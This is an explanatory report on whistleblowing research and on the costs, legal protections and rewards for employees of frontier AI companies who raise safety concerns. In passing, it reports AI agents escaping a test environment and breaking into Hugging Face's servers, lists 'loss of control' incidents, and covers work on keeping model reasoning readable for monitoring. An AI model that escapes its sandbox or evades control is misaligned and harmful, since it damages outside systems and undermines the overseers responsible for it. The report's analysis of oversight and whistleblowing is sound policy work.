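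The result for fear is less secure than the result for compliance measures. When Oelrich used a different statistical method and kept only the firmest answers to the imagined case, the difference between real and imagined fear could easily have been due to chance. Dungan and colleagues also found that fear of reprisal predicted whether federal employees intended to report wrongdoing, but not whether they had reported it. The studies may disagree because Oelrich asked people what they had feared before they decided, while the federal survey asked everyone, including those who had already reported, about a possible future report. An employee who had suffered for reporting might fear doing it again more than a colleague who had stayed silent, which would hide the effect of fear on the earlier decision. Oelrich's measure of fear also included doubt that anyone would investigate properly, so part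 of its effect may come from people expecting a report to achieve little.

### Thirty famous whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied past whistleblowers to help governments design a reporting office for AI. They drew 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Fraud and safety violations were the most common kinds of wrongdoing. The whistleblowers were 45 on average, and at least half had a postgraduate degree. Nearly all were insiders, mostly executives or mid-level employees.

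Beri filled in 58 fields for each case from interviews, news reports and academic work, typically in 90 to 180 minutes. To guard against flattering self-descriptions, he looked for several accounts of each case and compared the whistleblower's incentives with those of other people, including colleagues who had kept quiet. He marked a motive "unclear" when the evidence was thin. The results were as follows:

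| | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Motives** | | | |
| Moral concern | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| Grudge | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Money | 8 | 22 | 0 |
| Protection or anonymity | 8 | 19 | 3 |
| Gain in social standing | 1 | 19 | 10 |
| **Deterrents** | | | |
| Loss of social standing | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |
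| Harm to the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 |

Moral motives appeared in at least 87 percent of the 30 cases, grudges in at least 33 percent and money in 27 percent. Many people had more than one motive, and between 2 and 11 acted on moral motives alone. A grudge doesn't make a report false, and an employee may resent a manager because of the wrongdoing itself.

The figure for money is hard to interpret because only four of the 30 reported through a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker still recommend rewards, but largely because of other research on whether rewards work. The wish for social standing appeared only once, but ten cases were unclear, and people have good reason to hide this motive.

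Between 57 and 67 percent of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form, followed by unjust dismissal, and at least four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43 to 57 percent but helped 17 to 30 percent. Erin Brockovich, an outsider, was among those who benefited, receiving $2.5 million after the case against the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. Only four of the whistleblowers are known to have sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

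Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent made their last one outside it. Similarly, 18 of the drug company insiders had first tried to solve the problem internally, including one who went from the head of a department up to the chief executive. The lists exaggerate this pattern because people are unlikely to become famous when a manager quietly fixes the problem after an internal report.

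Studying famous cases may also overstate how often whistleblowers have moral motives. Suppose that half of 1,000 whistleblowers have moral motives, and that journalists and campaigners prefer a sympathetic hero, so 30 of those 500 become famous, compared with 5 of the other 500. Moral motives would then appear in 30 of 35 famous cases, or 86 percent, almost exactly the proportion that Beri and Baker found. Their sample also includes only people whose reports eventually succeeded. Those who gave up after a manager ignored them may have had different motives, or they may have had the same motives but been less lucky.

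Reading the sources carefully cannot remove this bias, and it can only partly correct for self-flattery, because journalists often learn a whistleblower's motives from the whistleblower. Beri did not mark moral concern as absent in any of the cases, but almost anyone who exposes fraud or danger can point to a moral reason, so finding one is weak evidence that it was decisive. The table's evidence on deterrents is limited in a different way, because all 30 people reported despite them. Retaliation may have been a much greater obstacle for people who never reported.

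### Whistleblowers who stood to gain money

Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had been paid after reporting fraud against the US government, so self-interest could easily explain why they reported it. Under the False Claims Act, someone who knows of such a fraud can sue on the government's behalf and normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the Justice Department joins the case. The interviewees' median payment was $3 million after legal fees and taxes, and the largest was $42 million.

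Even so, every one of them denied that the reward had motivated them to take part in the lawsuit. Integrity was the most common motive, named by 11 people, fewer than half of the group. Seven cited altruism or public safety, seven cited justice, and five wanted to protect themselves from blame for the company's conduct. Some gave more than one reason.

Parts of their histories support what they said. The 18 insiders who first complained to the company could not have earned a reward by doing so. Eleven of the 26 initially refused to join the questionable practices, and the insiders among them said their sales then fell behind those of colleagues who took part. Only six had set out to use the reward law. The others used it after consulting a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or after family or friends encouraged them to sue.

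These facts come from the same interviews but are easier to check than motives, and they suggest that money did not prompt most of the reports. It may still have kept people going through the lawsuits, which took 4.9 years on average. One person recalled spending about 30 hours a week on the case in the early years.

Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledged that interviewees may have given socially desirable answers. Drug and Device Law Blog's *New England Journal of Medicine Strays* (2010) was harsher, calling the research "really a summary of conversations". That fairly describes what interviews can provide, but it doesn't show that the interviewees were wrong about themselves. Selection is also a problem, because the Justice Department helped to identify the cases, all of which ended in a settlement, and 16 of the 42 whistleblowers the researchers found did not give an interview.

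### What silent colleagues could reveal

Despite these objections, the evidence supports a modest version of the moral account. Some people made sacrifices before they had any prospect of a reward, and federal employees who reported misconduct expressed somewhat more concern for others than those who saw it and kept quiet. That comparison is more informative than the 87 percent figure because it includes people who did not act, but it does not show that whistleblowers are morally exceptional.

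Silent colleagues might care just as much about the public but have less evidence, larger debts or a more hostile manager. The pharmaceutical whistleblowers' remarks about their colleagues' families suggest this. Many of those who spoke of bringing criminals to justice were also new employees who felt like outsiders in the company. They may have spoken up because they had weaker ties to the people they were reporting, rather than a stronger sense of justice. If differences like these decide who speaks up, protecting people's income or giving them a trustworthy channel should bring more reports, even if nobody's values change. Such measures would achieve less if silent colleagues do care less.

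Beri and Baker collected some information on colleagues who had kept quiet, but it was too sparse and imprecise to publish. A better study would measure employees' values and financial circumstances in advance, wait until some of them saw wrongdoing, and then compare those who reported it with those who saw the same thing and kept quiet. It would have to be very large to tell us much about safety. At the rates in the federal survey, about 1,000 of 10,000 employees would see misconduct in a year, and only about 40 of them would see a danger to the public. If half of those 40 reported it, researchers would be comparing 20 people with 20 others, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference in values.

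## What has speaking up cost employees of AI companies?

Employees of frontier AI companies who speak up face the same risks as whistleblowers in other industries, along with several unusual ones. Few have spoken up publicly, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases in which the employee and the company give different accounts.

### What these employees stand to lose

AI companies pay their researchers partly in equity, meaning shares or similar rights to part of the company's value. Equity usually "vests", or becomes the employee's, in instalments over about four years. A researcher with a $2 million award on that schedule who leaves after 18 months keeps $750,000 and gives up $1.25 million. Even vested equity can discourage people from leaving a private company, because its shares don't trade on a stock exchange and employees may need the company's help to sell them. A report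 that delays a product can also lower the value of the company's shares, costing the reporter and their colleagues money even if nobody retaliates.

Besides non-disparagement agreements, employees may sign confidentiality agreements, which forbid them to reveal company secrets. In AI, these secrets are hard to separate from information about safety. To judge a danger, an outsider may need to know how a model reasons, which competitors would also like to know.

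The labour market for AI safety researchers is small. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, reports a guess by Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, that the 1,386 signatories of a petition made up about 8 to 10 percent of staff at frontier companies. If so, these companies employ only about 14,000 to 17,000 people, and safety specialists are a fraction of them. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety committees, describes careers that took them between OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests AI models. Someone who falls out with one of these employers could lose access to a large share of the suitable jobs, especially if the other employers need that company's permission to study its models.

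Some employees could also lose the right to stay in the country. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa, which requires an employer's sponsorship, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change immigration status or leave. This is a good reason to expect foreign employees to be more cautious about speaking up, but that is a prediction rather than a finding.

Many of the dangers that worry these employees involve no illegal conduct. The drug company insiders could point to fraud, but an AI researcher may believe that a lawful training run is reckless, or that a new design will make models too hard to supervise. Such a report is partly a forecast, so colleagues can disagree with it in good faith, a regulator may have no power to act on it, and laws that protect people who report crimes may not apply.

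### Kokotajlo refuses to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). OpenAI gave departing staff a non-disparagement agreement that also forbade them to reveal its existence. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, risking nearly $2 million, which was most of what his family owned.

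Vox reported the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their non-disparagement agreements, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

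If Altman was right that OpenAI had never used this power, the provision had cost nobody any equity. But the threat could still have silenced former employees who signed, because they had no way of knowing that OpenAI wouldn't carry it out.

Kokotajlo's refusal is unusually good evidence of motive, because he accepted the risk before he knew that OpenAI would back down, and nobody was offering to pay him for speaking. It also produced a public good in Olson's sense, since one person took the risk and former colleagues who had signed regained their freedom to speak. His refusal is weaker evidence of how many others shared his convictions, because equally worried colleagues may have signed.

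### Aschenbrenner and the brainstorming document

OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in the same month over an alleged leak. He disputed this, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He had also taken concerns about the company's security to its board, and he believes this was the real reason he was fired. OpenAI told the New York Times that his concerns had not led to his dismissal.

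Both sides agree that he raised concerns and shared a document, so the order of events doesn't show which of these led OpenAI to fire him. OpenAI might have resented his warning and looked for an excuse, or it might have fired anyone who shared a document like that. The most useful comparison would be with a colleague who shared a similar document but had never criticised OpenAI, but outsiders don't know whether there was one.

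Thezvi finds Aschenbrenner's account credible and notes that, according to it, OpenAI told him explicitly which action it fired him for. The explanation made the company look worse. If OpenAI learned from this to explain less, its later silence about other dismissals would be weak evidence that it had no good reason for them.

### Three dismissals in one afternoon

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on the "chain of thought", the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer. They wanted companies to preserve this text because people can read it for signs of what a model is planning.

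Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a proposal that Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research drafted in the summer of 2026. It said companies should avoid AI designs that reason with fewer written steps. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and helped to write a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent Greenblatt a version of the second proposal without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

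Korbak's contact with outsiders began after OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI allowed METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to make a limited inquiry and assigned Korbak to work with it. METR brought in Greenblatt to help analyse the records, and he and Korbak exchanged messages on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Inside the company, Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property confidential.

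On 1 September, the news site The Information published a story about the design of Astra, OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI began to look for the source, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

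The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different explanation. Their accounts appear in Hindustan Times, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) and *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three people who support AI whistleblowers.

| Researcher | Reason that the researcher reports | The researcher's reply |
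|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had used unsanctioned channels to communicate with a third party | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and had removed sensitive details |
| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to end her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately |

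All three deny that they ever shared confidential information outside the company. Greenblatt denies that he leaked any to The Information.

OpenAI gave a different account in a statement of 9 October, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). Its research leaders said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. They said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and they praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the email itself. OpenAI later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety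 researchers over Signal chats*, but did not describe it publicly.

### Which account fits the evidence?

Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that he was allowed to say so. The three recall in their letter that employees could disagree openly until the dismissals, and they report that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition to slow AI development. It therefore seems unlikely that OpenAI dismissed the three for their opinions alone. OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to protect the design of its models. Even Anthropic, which soon afterwards promised METR access much like an employee's, told its own staff not to discuss model designs with METR.

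Other evidence favours the researchers. Two of the three explanations concern contact with outside safety groups, and OpenAI had at least partly authorised that contact. Wang's explanation is puzzling if the company did not mind her access to the email. Outsiders also cannot check the further breach that OpenAI says it found, though Thezvi acknowledges that the company may have legal and ethical reasons to keep the details private.

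Balesni has suggested a less sinister explanation, "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". He says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. If they then looked for employees who talked to Greenblatt, they would have found safety researchers first, whether or not any of them had leaked. Such an investigation would put people whose work involves contact with outsiders at greater risk, even if nobody at the company was hostile to safety. But OpenAI also questioned others, which suggests it had some reason, good or bad, for singling out these three.

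The disappearing messages don't help either side much. Korbak calls them basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect employees from hackers. But once a message is deleted, an investigator can't tell whether it contained a secret or something harmless, and the employee loses evidence that could clear them.

Judging by the public evidence, contact with outsiders probably contributed to at least two of the dismissals, but that evidence doesn't show whether the contact broke a clear rule. It is also unclear whether the three were whistleblowers, because if their accounts are true, they disclosed nothing forbidden and were doing work the company had approved.

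Whoever was right about the dismissals, their effect on colleagues is much the same, because employees who don't know exactly what is allowed have reason to be more cautious than the rules require. For someone with $1.25 million of unvested equity, even a 2 percent chance that a conversation will lead to dismissal is an expected loss of $25,000, before counting salary or reputation. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. This is second-hand evidence from someone in dispute with the company, but it is what the incentives would lead us to expect. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A clear rule would reduce the risk to employees even if the dispute over the dismissals were never settled.

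### The response from outside

On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They asked for answers by 13 November.

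The lawmakers' letter also cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter. The two employees used an internal channel, as most people who report wrongdoing do, and the break-in suggests that their concern was reasonable. If they kept their jobs, reporting may have done them little harm, but it apparently achieved little too. Colleagues who heard about it could conclude that reporting was pointless, even if they thought it was safe.

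ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that the company announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. The agreements gave employees a new group of outsiders to talk to, though not in private. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if Apollo's assessors are approached by someone OpenAI has not approved in advance, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

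The agreement with METR is also weak evidence against an industry-wide blacklist, because OpenAI signed it after METR had hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators reportedly suspected of the leak. But Greenblatt had never been an OpenAI employee, so his experience may not reassure people who are.

### Why some leave instead

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and published his letter to colleagues. He wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people and organisations to let their values govern their actions. He did not accuse Anthropic of any specific wrongdoing. He hoped to study poetry next. By leaving, he gave up a senior research post and any unvested equity.

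Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly in September, warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance that their products would wipe out humanity. The warning spread widely online. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in had shaken him, according to Hindustan Times, and he left days after it appeared. NDTV reported that he quit before his equity vested, so he probably gave up a substantial sum, although the amount depends on how much equity Anthropic had awarded him.

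Neither man's complaint suited an internal channel. A compliance office can investigate a skipped test, but it cannot do much about an employee's belief that the whole industry is moving too fast. The event that alarmed Coxon happened at a competitor, and a policy change at Anthropic alone would not have prevented a similar one. Both men combined what Hirschman called exit and voice, and their words carried more weight because they gave something up by leaving.

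Balesni, Korbak and Wang had stayed and argued from inside. They had access that former employees lose, including to senior executives and to evidence from a serious accident. OpenAI's leaders said they agreed with the three that models need to be kept open to monitoring. But because they stayed, the company could dismiss them at a time and for a reason of its choosing, whereas Sharma and Coxon could choose when to leave and what to say.

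The evidence doesn't establish that leaving worked better than staying. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both endorsed the idea of "pacing" AI development soon after Coxon resigned. But METR's report had just caused public alarm, and employees at several companies had already signed the petition, so the timing doesn't show how much Coxon's resignation contributed. Wang's co-authors credit her with coining the term "pacing" while she was still at OpenAI.

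### Publicity, job offers and ordinary disagreement

The prospect of publicity may have made public resignations from AI companies more attractive, but it seems a poor explanation for all of them. Some people may want the attention, even if they rarely admit it, and the motive is plausible in AI because many people who worry about the technology admire those who leave on principle. But Coxon could not have known that his warning would spread, while the loss of his equity was certain. Kokotajlo refused to sign before the press made his refusal famous.

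The prospect of another job deserves more weight because it reduces what a person gives up. A researcher who forfeits $1.25 million of equity but has an offer elsewhere that includes $1 million gives up a net $250,000. Among former insiders, Kokotajlo went on to lead a forecasting group and Aschenbrenner started an investment fund. Their later success does not prove that they expected it, but people whose skills are in demand can take more risks than colleagues who depend on one employer. If so, whether employees speak publicly depends on their job prospects as well as their conscience.

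Ordinary disagreement is harder to separate from whistleblowing. Korbak and Glaese differed over how much METR should see, and a reasonable manager could have taken either side. Sharma's letter reads partly as an account of a change of vocation. Researchers in every field leave over strategy, and journalists may describe an AI researcher's departure as a safety warning because that makes a better story. However, a person with only an ordinary disagreement would probably move to a rival with a better strategy, but Coxon's objection applied to the rivals too.

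Several of these explanations can be true of the same person. For example, a job offer might explain why someone left in September rather than the following year, and fear of a catastrophe might explain why they left publicly.

### A handful of cases

The seven people named here are a tiny fraction of the workforce, and most of them worked on safety or governance. Their cases show that an employee can lose a job, or risk a fortune, after a dispute connected with safety. They don't show how often this happens, because the news doesn't cover problems that managers quietly fix or employees who stay silent. Missing the quiet fixes makes speaking up look more dangerous than it is, while missing the silent employees makes it look less dangerous, and these errors may not cancel out.

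Even with a full answer to the House Democrats' question about other dismissals, judging the risk of speaking up would also require the number of safety complaints. Three dismissals after 10 complaints would suggest a much higher risk than three after 1,000. A company could publish both figures each year, along with the number of complaints that led to a change, without naming anyone.

Surveys could reach employees who kept quiet. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that campaigns for employee protections, has designed one with Coventry University for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. The non-profit asks what concerns employees might raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels they could use. It intends to publish a report.

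Anonymity makes such a survey possible but also limits it. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer, so AIWI may not be able to tell whether silence is common across companies or concentrated in one. AIWI also has to confirm that respondents work in frontier AI without identifying them. It plans to do this partly by asking trivial questions that only an insider could answer and by looking for contradictory responses. These checks should catch careless impostors, but perhaps not a former employee or a well-informed outsider.

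A larger problem is that employees who have kept quiet about a danger have more reason to answer a whistleblowing group's questions than colleagues with no complaint. If they were ten times as likely to take part, a true rate of 10 percent would appear in the results as 53 percent. The survey of US federal employees reduced this problem by inviting particular employees, most of whom replied. AIWI has no list of employees, but the companies do, and they could let an independent body invite a random sample without seeing the answers themselves.

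## Do legal protection, anonymity and payment bring more reports?

Employees who report a danger will probably lose something by it, and the public may not benefit. Governments and companies can reduce or offset that loss by punishing retaliation, keeping the employee's name secret or paying for the information. The evidence is strongest for payment, because American law has long offered rewards for some kinds of report and not others, which lets researchers compare them. The main AI laws, however, offer protection but no payment.

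### What rewards have achieved in other industries

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care but only 14 percent in other industries. Health companies did much of their business with government programmes, so their employees could often sue under the False Claims Act and keep a share of what the government recovered, which most employees in other industries could not do.

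Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards. For instance, billing fraud leaves records that many employees can see. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos made a closer comparison in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), using court rulings that made False Claims Act suits more rewarding in some parts of the United States than in others. Employees filed more suits where the expected rewards rose, and the extra suits do not appear to have been weaker. The study is rare in whistleblowing research because it observed what people did when one incentive changed.

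The SEC's reward programme pays 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and awarded more than $255 million to 47 people, an average of roughly $5.4 million each. Two people sent more than 14,000 of those tips, but even without them the SEC received over 200 tips for every person it paid. An employee with good evidence has better odds than this ratio suggests, because many tips are weak and most awards concern tips from earlier years. Still, few people could sensibly rely on getting an award. The number of tips doesn't show that rewards caused them, since people also complain to agencies that pay nothing.

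### Do rewards put off people with a conscience?

Payment can weaken moral motives, as may have happened when Swiss residents were offered money to accept nuclear waste. Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The Incentives Matrix*, tested whether this happens with reporting. They described an employer's illegal conduct to more than 2,000 American employees and varied what the law offered or demanded, such as a reward, protection from retaliation or a duty to report. Rewards made little difference when respondents thought the conduct was seriously wrong, and more difference when they did not. A small reward could lead to fewer intended reports than no reward.

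Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, ran a laboratory experiment with real money. Some participants worked for a pretend company that could profit by breaking a rule and harming other participants, who played the public. Rewards made employees significantly more likely to report, and did not substantially weaken the motives that came from expecting public approval or disapproval. Public judgment encouraged reports when the public understood the harm, but discouraged them when it did not. A researcher who warns that a new design will make a model's reasoning unreadable may therefore get less public support than someone who reports a poisoned river.

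Offering a reward that people are unlikely to receive may be worse than offering none. In *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* (2017), Berger, Perreault and Wainberg found that a reward programme could discourage people from reporting fraud promptly when the fraud seemed unlikely to qualify for payment. Perhaps the programme led them to treat reporting as a financial decision, and they expected to gain little from it.

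On this evidence, large and credible rewards bring more reports, and the risk of crowding out moral motives comes mainly from small or unlikely ones. Feldman and Lobel's results suggest that money would matter least to an employee who fears that a model could kill thousands of people. But that employee may still be unable to afford the financial loss from reporting, which can be very large at an AI company.

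### How large would an award have to be?

Suppose that an employee has $2 million of equity and sees a 50 percent chance of losing it after a report. The expected loss is $1 million. Suppose also that the law pays 30 percent of any fine, and that the employee has a 10 percent chance of receiving the award. Each dollar of the fine is then worth 3 cents to the employee, so the fine must reach about $33 million for the expected award to cover the expected loss:

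0.5 × $2 million ÷ (0.3 × 0.1) = $33.3 million

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). It offers whistleblowers no award. If it paid 30 percent, a single maximum fine would be worth $30,000 to this employee, or 3 percent of the expected loss. The employee would break even only if the state proved 34 violations and each drew the maximum fine.

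The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Fine needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | $33.3 million |
| The chance of an award falls from 10 to 5 percent | $66.7 million |
| The chance of losing the equity falls from 50 to 10 percent | $6.7 million |
| The employee would give up $500,000 to protect the public | $16.7 million |

Legal protection that actually prevented retaliation would reduce the necessary fine by four-fifths. A strong conscience also helps, but in this example it offsets only half of the expected loss. The calculation leaves out salary, legal fees and the years that a case can take. It also treats a certain $1 million and an even chance of $2 million as equivalent, which they aren't for someone whose savings are mostly equity.

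A share of an EU fine would be large enough to change the financial case for reporting. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or $150 million for a company with a turnover of $5 billion. On the same assumptions, an award from that fine would be worth $4.5 million, but the Act pays informants no share.

Offering a share of a fine also doesn't help people who report a danger that is legal, because no one is fined. It is easier to cover their legal fees and lost income, which can be done whether or not anyone broke a law. AIWI, for example, offers defence grants to insiders.

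### Does protection change behaviour?

The effect of a ban on retaliation is hard to measure because governments often pass such bans after a scandal, when people may report more anyway. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tests the question indirectly. When American states raised unemployment benefits, employees stood to lose less money if they were dismissed, but the law on reporting stayed the same. Complaints to regulators about workplace safety increased. This supports the view that some employees stay silent because they fear losing income, not because they are indifferent, though these benefits matter much less to an AI researcher with $2 million of equity than to most workers.

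Legal protection can bring false reports as well as truthful ones. *Whistleblower Protection: Theory and Experimental Evidence* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which employees could avoid dismissal for poor work by accusing their manager. Protection encouraged truthful reports, but rules that protected anyone who claimed to believe in wrongdoing also encouraged false ones. A regulator then has more reports to read and less reason to trust each one. The main AI proposals limit this problem by requiring a reasonable basis for the belief, but they don't require the employee to be right.

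### Whom the AI laws cover

Three legal regimes matter most to employees of frontier AI companies. None of them pays a reward for a report.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force; covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | A bill, pending in early November 2026 |
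| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the Act | Breaches of EU law in the areas covered | Breaches of federal law, poor responses to serious dangers, and lapses in security |
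| To whom | The state's Attorney General, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority to act | Internal channels, authorities and, under conditions, the public | Supervisors and others in the company with authority to act, regulators, law enforcement, or Congress |

SB 53's definition of a covered employee is narrow. A safety researcher who assesses severe risks qualifies, but a product engineer who happens to notice a skipped test may not. Other California law protects that engineer when reporting a breach of the law, but not necessarily when reporting a danger. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly, according to *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* in Transformer, a publication on AI policy.

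In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Luskin criticizes SB 53 but welcomes its requirement that companies post employees' rights in the workplace. These notices may be useful, since federal employees who had learned about their rights were more likely to keep a report internal, where a manager can act on it quickly.

In late 2025, the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, opened a secure online tool that lets employees report suspected breaches of the AI Act directly to it, anonymously if they wish. Anyone in the world can probably send the office useful information about a model sold in Europe, but a European directive is unlikely to prevent an American employer from dismissing an employee in San Francisco for doing so.

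For American employees outside California, protection depends on a patchwork of laws written for other purposes. Employees of listed companies with AI products may be protected under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if they report securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Protection under that law has also depended heavily on definitions. According to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), two of the lawmakers who wrote it complained that the Labor Department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later amended the law to cover subsidiaries.

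Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the US Congress with co-sponsors from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it quickly in the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still debating what to add to that bill at the start of December. If neither bill passes with the protections before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

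### Dangers that break no law

Many whistleblower laws protect people who report a crime or a breach of regulations. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the Hugging Face break-in to show why these laws may not protect someone who warns of a danger in advance. Suppose an employee had realised beforehand that OpenAI's agents might escape from a test, and had warned a government agency. The break-in would not have happened yet, so the employee might not have been able to name a law that the company was violating. It is unclear whether any existing protection would have applied.

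SB 53 goes further than such laws by protecting reports about certain dangers, but it sets a high threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An incident that an employee expects to cause 40 serious injuries and $900 million in property damage would fall below both thresholds.

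The employee could instead report a breach of the Act, which does not have to meet these thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a developer promises in its framework to run a test before release and managers skip it, the developer has broken the law and a covered employee can report it. The law therefore gives some force to promises that were once voluntary. It may also lead companies to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate than one with dates, tests and limits.

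The federal bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, a phrase that federal law has used for government employees for decades. The bill does not require 50 casualties, but it defines the reportable violation as a failure to respond appropriately to such a danger. Gitau and colleagues object that an employee might then have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A company could cite almost any response, such as a meeting or a new checklist, as proof that it had acted appropriately.

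They advocate stronger protection and may be exaggerating the burden, since the bill also covers employees who reasonably believe that a violation occurred. Even so, a lawyer could not tell an employee in advance what counts as an appropriate response, and people with a lot to lose will want to know before they report. Removing the phrase would make the bill easier to rely on.

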